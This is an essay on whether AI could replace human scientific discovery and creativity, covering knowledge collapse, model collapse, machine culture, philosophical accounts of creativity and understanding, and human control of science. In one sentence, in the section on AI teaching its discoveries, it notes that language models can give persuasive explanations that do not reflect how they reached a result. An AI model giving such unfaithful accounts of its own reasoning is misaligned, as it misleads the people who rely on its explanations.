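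The two studies can both be right, because one scores individual papers and the other measures the range of many papers together. If a thousand dermatologists each combined skin photographs with image-recognition software, each paper would cite an unusual mixture of journals, but all the papers would cover much the same topic. The first result may also overstate novelty, since a biologist who uses AI has to cite computer science as well as biology.

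AI can also widen research by supplying data where there was little. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Early drug development has not yet shifted similarly. If AI research gathers where data are plentiful, an AI that produces good data about neglected subjects can draw scientists toward them.

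### Knowledge collapse

Besides making work less varied, AI could in the long run lead people to learn less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but they don't benefit from that addition themselves. AI gives accurate advice about the case, so people study less. In the basic version of the model, AI doesn't discover any general knowledge.

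General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. In simplified notation:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *s*

*X* is the precision of general knowledge, *E* is what this generation's study adds to it, and *s* is how much the world changes. If *s* is 0.1 and *E* is 5, *X* stays at 5. If *E* fell to 2 and remained there, *X* would decline toward 3.6. But as *X* declines, people in the model study even less, because knowledge of a particular case is worth less when general knowledge is poor.

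How far this decline goes depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards of studying. If the elasticity of their effort is below 4, general knowledge shrinks but settles above zero. If it is above 4, general knowledge can disappear completely, and always does once AI's advice is accurate enough. At an elasticity of 4, halving the reward for studying would cut effort to a sixteenth, so total collapse requires a very strong response, though partial loss does not. In both cases, better AI advice can improve people's welfare up to a point, after which the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite early signs that people contribute less to shared knowledge, such as reduced activity on the programming site Stack Overflow.

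Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation as identical people who all make the same effort and never overlap with the next generation. If almost everyone in the example above stopped studying but a few enthusiasts kept adding 0.1, or 2% of the original amount, general knowledge would settle at about 0.95, nearly a fifth of its original level, instead of falling to zero.

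The assumption that AI discovers no general knowledge matters even more to whether AI could replace human discovery. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that produces some general knowledge without people. If AI's work is an imperfect substitute for human study, the same forces operate, but general knowledge no longer falls to zero. If it were a perfect substitute, people could stop studying and general knowledge could still grow. The danger in the model therefore arises when AI discourages people from learning before it can make their discoveries for them.

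Zhong and colleagues reach a similar warning by extending Henrich's model of how groups improve by copying their best member. They assume that AI reduces both *a*, the loss in copying, and *b*, the spread of results. They distinguish two ways of using it. People who use AI as a complement take its advice but do most of the work themselves. In one illustration, this lowers *a* by 20% and *b* by 5%. People who use AI as a substitute let it produce most of the work, which lowers both by half. (The terms here describe how people use AI, not its effect on demand for labour.)

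Putting these numbers into Henrich's formula for a group of 1,000 with *a*/*b* = 6 shows the trade-off. If everyone uses AI as a substitute, average skill rises by 4.2*b* in the first generation, compared with 2.7*b* if everyone uses it as a complement. After that, the substitute group gains only 0.74*b* per generation, while the complement group gains 2.3*b*. A group without AI gains 1.49*b* per generation. Substitute use helps at once because people copy the best work more accurately, but it produces fewer of the lucky exceptions that the next generation needs. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, where AI use spread gradually, the complement group took the lead after 18 generations, each of which is one round of learning and need not last 25 years.

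People still have a reason to choose substitute use because it gives them better results than complement use in any one generation. In the simulations, substitute use took over unless people learned overwhelmingly from their own group, which gave groups of complement users time to pull ahead. The percentages are illustrations rather than measurements, and the AI in this model makes no discoveries of its own. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that AI might speed up each round of learning enough for culture to advance a long way before progress stalled.

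### Model collapse

AI systems can lose variety in much the same way as people. Suppose one in 1,000 stories written by a model has an unusual plot, and developers train a new model only on 1,000 of that model's stories. There is about a 37% chance that none of them has that plot (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The new model and any later models trained on its output may then never produce it. Over many generations this process, called model collapse, leaves only a few common kinds of output. Errors can also build up, because each model learns the previous model's mistakes.

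The known remedy for model collapse is to keep human data in the training set. If the original human stories make up half of every training set, the unusual plot appears in at least one in 2,000 of the stories each new model is trained on, even if the AI half has lost it. This remedy requires only old human work, so model collapse is a good reason to preserve archives but a weaker reason to think that AI will always need living authors.

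An archive goes out of date, since it contains nothing about later events or styles. New human work is also becoming harder to identify because so many new books contain AI text. A reliable outside check can also help prevent a model from collapsing when it trains on its own output. AlphaGo Zero trained on millions of its own games without collapsing because the result of each game provided information it didn't already have. A proof checker can similarly keep false proofs out of the training data, though it can't stop a model from using the same few methods every time.

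AI may also learn from opinions that it has influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that trains on what people believe and then reports a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights improves what people learn across a wide range of conditions. Replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This is a reason to keep AI systems varied even if each is accurate.

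### Machine culture

Culture changes because new ideas appear, people pass them on, and some spread while others die out. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or help spread, and describe how AI now takes part in all three processes.

AI can change what people do by giving them new ideas. The quality of professional Go players' moves barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose quickly after AlphaGo's victory. Besides copying the program, players began to make moves unlike either AlphaGo's or those of earlier players. A chatbot can also pass on what it has absorbed from millions of texts, and may help to preserve dying languages. But if people let it rewrite their work, it can erode the languages and customs for which it has little data. Recommendation software selects which books, songs and people its users come across. On the social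 network X, for example, suggestions of whom to follow mostly benefited already popular users.

AI could keep a field going without people if it could do all three jobs in that field. Formalization comes close. In the Fermat project, agents proved intermediate results, shared them and used Lean to reject failed proofs, but people had supplied the original proof. In fiction, AI can write and recommend novels, but its recommendations depend on what people buy and finish. AI would still need human readers, but that wouldn't keep novelists employed.

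## What philosophers count as discovery and creativity

If machines kept writing novels and proving theorems after people had stopped, philosophers would still disagree about whether the machines were creating or discovering anything. Some judge only the output, while others also consider how it was produced, who made it, or whether a community has accepted it. If output is enough, an AI replaces a person by producing equally good work. On the stricter views, something could be lost even if the work were just as good.

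### New to one mind or to everyone

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2004) calls ideas and objects creative if they are new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who, without having read *Macbeth*, compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. The girl has been psychologically creative, although Shakespeare had the idea first.

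The distinction resembles the one between the individual and collective standards, but neither kind of creativity requires outperforming anyone. A new limerick can be historically creative without surpassing English literature. The distinction is harder to apply to an AI than to a child, because outsiders can't easily establish what a model has absorbed from its training data. If the Copenhagen biologists found the CRISPR-like enzyme system first, the finding by Claude's agents was not historically creative. It could still have been psychologically creative, but only if the idea was new to Claude.

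### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden describes three ways of being creative. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as cartoonists did when they drew Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London known for his love of newts, with a newt's crest and tail. Her best example of a program that could do this made puns for eight-year-olds. In 2004 she expected combining ideas this way to be difficult for computers, because it takes knowledge as rich as a person's and a sense of which links are worth making.

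Language models now have a large store of knowledge, and much of AI's best mathematical work in 2026 combined existing ideas, including the August result on the zeta function and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify which combinations work. There is no comparable check for metaphors, which may be one reason models repeatedly compare time to a river.

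The second way is to explore what an existing style of thinking allows. A street artist explores when she finds that her usual way of sketching can also capture the tilt of a head. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits because it is a map of the kind mathematicians had studied for decades. The new algorithm for 3-SAT also fits because it follows the ordinary rules for algorithms.

The third way is to transform the style itself, so that people can think things the old rules excluded. The composer Arnold Schoenberg did this when he gave up the traditional idea of a key and arranged the twelve notes of the scale so that none dominated. Computers have been able to do this in a weak sense for decades. Boden describes programs that randomly changed their own rules and produced startling images. Deciding which images were worth keeping was difficult, so the programmers left that to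 people, such as gallery visitors.

None of the 2026 results is a clear case of transformation in the full sense. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis caused the astonishment that Boden associates with transformation, because most computer scientists had thought it impossible. But it overturned a belief without changing what counts as an algorithm or a proof. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain a new way of thinking, but nobody understands it well enough to say. In August Jedlička wrote that AI had made no discovery that changed a field's basic outlook, and the autumn's results don't clearly prove him wrong.

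Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, maintained that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, so she saw no barrier in principle. Transformation is also rare among people. Requiring it of AI means comparing AI with Schoenberg or Einstein, so an AI that never managed it could still replace most people who compose or do research for a living. But a culture without it would probably run short of new styles eventually.

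### How the work came about

A creative process and an uncreative one can produce the same result. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2025) gives the example of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each sum to 101, or 5,050 in total. A computer that adds the numbers one at a time gets the same answer without using the pattern. Most philosophers agree that luck and brute force don't count as creative, however good the result.

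Duede focuses mainly on what he calls disciplinary creativity, the creative use of a field's own expertise on a problem the field values. By this definition, the proof of the four colour theorem qualifies even though a computer checked thousands of cases, because two mathematicians had worked out which cases would be enough. He contrasts this with a 2023 result on cap sets, where the problem is to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid of 6,561 points so that no three lie on a line (including lines that wrap around the edges).

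A language model specialised in computer code wrote short programs to score each point, and another program used the scores to build a set, check it and record its size. The model then received some of the best programs and tried to improve on them. After about a million rounds, the system had a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Only the checking program contained mathematics specific to the problem. Duede concludes that the method was probably creative but displaced mathematical creativity, and he worries that such methods could make science less valuable as a pursuit.

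The results of 2026 fit Duede's contrast less neatly. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis relied heavily on number theorists' techniques, so the field's expertise was central to it. If a machine can have expertise, that proof meets Duede's definition. Jarred Sumner, who set Claude the task, didn't need to contribute any number theory to the August result. Such results still depend on mathematical expertise, but the people involved no longer need to have it.

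Other philosophers hold that creativity requires an agent. Berys Gaut argues that only beings capable of intention and skill can be creative, according to an article from the University of British Columbia. An oyster's pearl may be beautiful, but the oyster wasn't being creative. Lindsay Brainard's criteria are similar, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). She defines creativity as making something new through a process whose outcome isn't fixed in advance, and says it takes individual agency and deliberate critical thought.

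AI agents are less like an oyster than the image generators of a few years ago were. An oyster makes a pearl without evaluating it, but Claude tested and rejected hundreds of its own ideas before reaching the August result. Sumner supplied the goal, but employers also set goals for human researchers. Some AI systems have intentions if that means pursuing a goal, choosing the steps and correcting mistakes. Intention may also require conscious experience or desires of one's own, and nobody has shown that AI systems have either.

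Curiosity raises the same difficulty. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe game-playing programs whose designers rewarded them for actions with consequences the programs couldn't yet predict. The programs learned to play many computer games without using the score. They explored as a curious player would, but Krenn and Champion ask how close this is to human curiosity, which also involves feelings such as wonder.

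These conditions bear more on who deserves credit than on whether AI replaces people. A jeweller can sell a pearl even if the oyster deserves no credit for it, and a drug company can sell a medicine that no agent intended to make. The conditions matter more to people who value a work because a person meant to make it.

### When the community is the judge

In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly holds that an idea counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good. The highest kind of creativity, he argues, also changes what the community regards as good. His example is Schoenberg, who succeeded because listeners came to hear in his music a vision of what the modern world should be. Kelly grants that a machine could invent music as strange as Schoenberg's, but he says we would be wrong to hear a vision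 in it, because an algorithm is not a moral agent and has no view of how people should live.

This collective argument treats a human community as the AI's judge, whereas the comparison with humanity as a whole treats humanity as its competitor. A strong enough AI could outperform humanity, but no amount of ability is sufficient by itself when a community has to judge the AI.

But a community could accept a machine's work. Go players already play differently because of AlphaGo, although Kelly would reply that success in Go still means winning. Composers might one day adopt a machine's harmonies and come to prefer them. Kelly admits that people may begin to credit machines with creativity, but says that if so, "we will have denigrated ourselves". This reply implies that a community can be wrong to accept a work as creative, so its acceptance can't settle the matter. For Kelly, a work's creativity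 then depends on whether its maker can have a vision of human good, which is a claim about agency much like Gaut's.

Kelly could answer that a community's judgment must rest on true beliefs. Readers who admire a war memoir, for example, may stop admiring it when they learn that the author never saw the war. This is a good answer for works valued as a person's testimony, but it is less convincing for a musical technique, because human composers could use a machine's technique to express their own visions. The machine would then have changed the standards of music without having a vision, which Kelly thinks is impossible.

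He also argues that AI could never greatly surpass people in mathematics. If mathematicians can understand an AI's proof, he says, the AI hasn't greatly surpassed them, and if they can't, the supposed proof isn't one, because a proof has to convince someone. The first claim is mistaken, since understanding a result is often much easier than finding it, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis tests the second claim.

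### A proof that nobody can read

Reading the 17 million lines of the original Riemann proof would take a person almost twelve years, at one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year. The shorter version, with about 76,000 lines, would take less than three weeks, but someone who read every line might still not understand why the theorem is true. Kelly would say that mathematicians who accept the proof because programs have checked it are giving up their authority to machines.

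Whether the proof advanced mathematics depends on what counts as progress. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, contrast two views. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses as knowledge accumulates, while Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses as scientists come to grasp how to explain or predict more of the world. Progress on Bird's view may not be progress on Dellsén's, because people can acquire knowledge by trusting a reliable source but can understand something only by grasping it themselves.

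By Bird's account, the Riemann proof was progress as soon as the checks gave people good enough reason to believe it. Mathematicians now know the theorem and everything they had shown would follow from it. By Dellsén's account, the proof has achieved much less so far. Mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true and had worked out many of its consequences, so the proof made their predictions more certain but explained little.

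Heidari and Mohseni take the second view and would call the proof "verified" but not yet "understood". A result counts as understood only if members of the community can explain, criticise and defend it, and the community keeps the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI. They propose that papers state whether anyone can explain an AI's result, and whether their own arguments rely on results that nobody can explain. Because so much number theory depends on the Riemann hypothesis, many papers could soon have to disclose that they rely on such a result.

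Physics has the same problem as mathematics. Krenn and Champion report that an AI system designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than those people had designed. Krenn and his colleagues could calculate how the designs would perform, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't see why they worked. He did come to understand an AI-designed method of entangling photons, though it took weeks. He then helped build a program that draws its solutions as simplified graphs, so that physicists can recognise the idea and apply it elsewhere. This approach follows the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that people understand a theory when they can recognise its typical consequences without doing exact calculations.

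An AI might also teach what it has discovered. King describes a 2018 experiment in which people couldn't reliably work out a rule from examples, but could apply it to new cases after reading a learning program's definition of it. Their performance is better evidence of understanding than a fluent explanation, because language models can give persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they reached a result.

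So even if understanding is the aim of science, people don't have to make the discoveries. Machines could find the results and teach them to people, who would still have to understand them.

### Whether AI can belong to a scientific community

Individual scientists understand only a small part of science, so philosophers have also studied how a community knows things. Helen Longino argued that science gets its objectivity from criticism among people with different perspectives. AI agents can already take part in such criticism, as they did when they corrected one another in the Fermat project. But copies of a single model share many assumptions, so a thousand of them may add only a little variety to this criticism.

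Philip Kitcher studied how a community should divide its effort between competing approaches. Suppose two approaches to curing a disease have independent 60% and 30% chances of working, and half the researchers are enough to test either. The chance of a cure is 60% if everyone chooses the more promising approach, but 72% (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) if they split evenly. Human scientists may be reluctant to spend their careers on the less promising approach, but a laboratory can assign half its AI agents to it. AI could also make the division worse if every laboratory asked the same model which approach to take.

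Criticising others and dividing the work may not be enough for full membership. Heidari and Mohseni point out that AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that the community can't sanction them as it can a person. They accept that this could change, because communities decide whom to admit and have changed their minds before. But they argue that such a change wouldn't affect their conclusion, because if only the AI members understood a result, people would still be unable to judge or contest what the AI did with it.

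This defence is secure partly because it defines the goal as human understanding, which no machine can supply without human learners. Someone who wants a cure may not share that goal. Heidari and Mohseni concede that people could die if we insist on human-led research when AI would be faster. They would allow doctors to use treatments that work before anyone can explain them, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. In exceptional emergencies, they would let AI carry out the research without waiting for people to understand it, but only if the people affected or their representatives had decided this democratically.

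### What role remains for people

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, divide scientific work between AI and people by the kind of creativity it needs. They think AI excels at exploring the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for what existing knowledge puts within reach. This includes combining and extending known ideas, and they say it covers perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers. They say people, at their best, reframe problems, create new spaces of possibility and decide which results matter. This division is close to Boden's distinction between her first two kinds of creativity and her third.

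King accepts that much of this is true now, but not that it must remain so. He compares science with chess, where for a time a person and a program together could beat a program alone. As the programs improved, the person's contribution could become useless or even harmful. He also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Losses were most common in decision-making tasks, and gains were more likely in open-ended creative tasks. By the human obsolescence test, people add nothing to a task when AI outperforms them and their help lowers its performance.

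King's position is stronger, because Jimenez and colleagues give little evidence that AI can't learn to reframe a problem. AI already plays a part in choosing questions. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) describes rapidly growing efforts to have AI suggest research questions and hypotheses. In one such project, more than a hundred research leaders rated how interesting they found over 4,000 AI-generated ideas. Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting, so they can't yet tell a machine exactly what to aim for.

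People may keep the final say in science because of their authority rather than their ability. Krenn and Champion expect people to continue setting science's broad directions and allocating its resources. Heidari and Mohseni defend this role using Kitcher's later view that the people affected should decide what matters through deliberation. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the voters give the result its authority. King also wants people to set the objectives, but he would let AI generate its own questions within them.

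This is a good argument for keeping science under human control, but keeping that control wouldn't preserve many scientific careers, since citizens can vote to spend more on malaria without being malaria researchers. Heidari and Mohseni would keep more people involved. They want a named researcher to take responsibility for each question and conclusion, and they argue that a community can't check AI's work unless its members practise doing research. They cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. Universities and funders would have to pay for people to practise research even though AI could get the results sooner.

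### Creating for its own sake

Ted Chiang imagined the end of human discovery in a short story from 2000. In the story, enhanced "metahumans" do all the original science. As Kureha (2023) recounts in *Implications of Automating Science*, most human researchers have quit, and the rest try to interpret the metahumans' findings. Krenn and Champion think we are on the verge of such a world, and ask what will motivate scientists who have gone from explorers to students.

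Whether scientists would continue once machines always make discoveries first depends on why they became scientists. Krenn and Champion list competition among the motives of researchers today, and someone who works to be first would have little reason to continue. Others want to understand something or to make something themselves. Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding is an achievement valuable in its own right, and an AI can help a person understand a theorem but can't understand it for them.

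Likewise, making something oneself remains valuable however good AI's output becomes. Boden's twelve-year-old did something worthwhile even though Shakespeare had done it first, and it would have been just as worthwhile if a machine had done it first. People can still write songs for their friends or look for their own proof of a theorem that a computer has already checked. Replacement could make this harder by taking away the salaries and training that give people time and skill, and few people could afford equipment such as a particle accelerator on their own.
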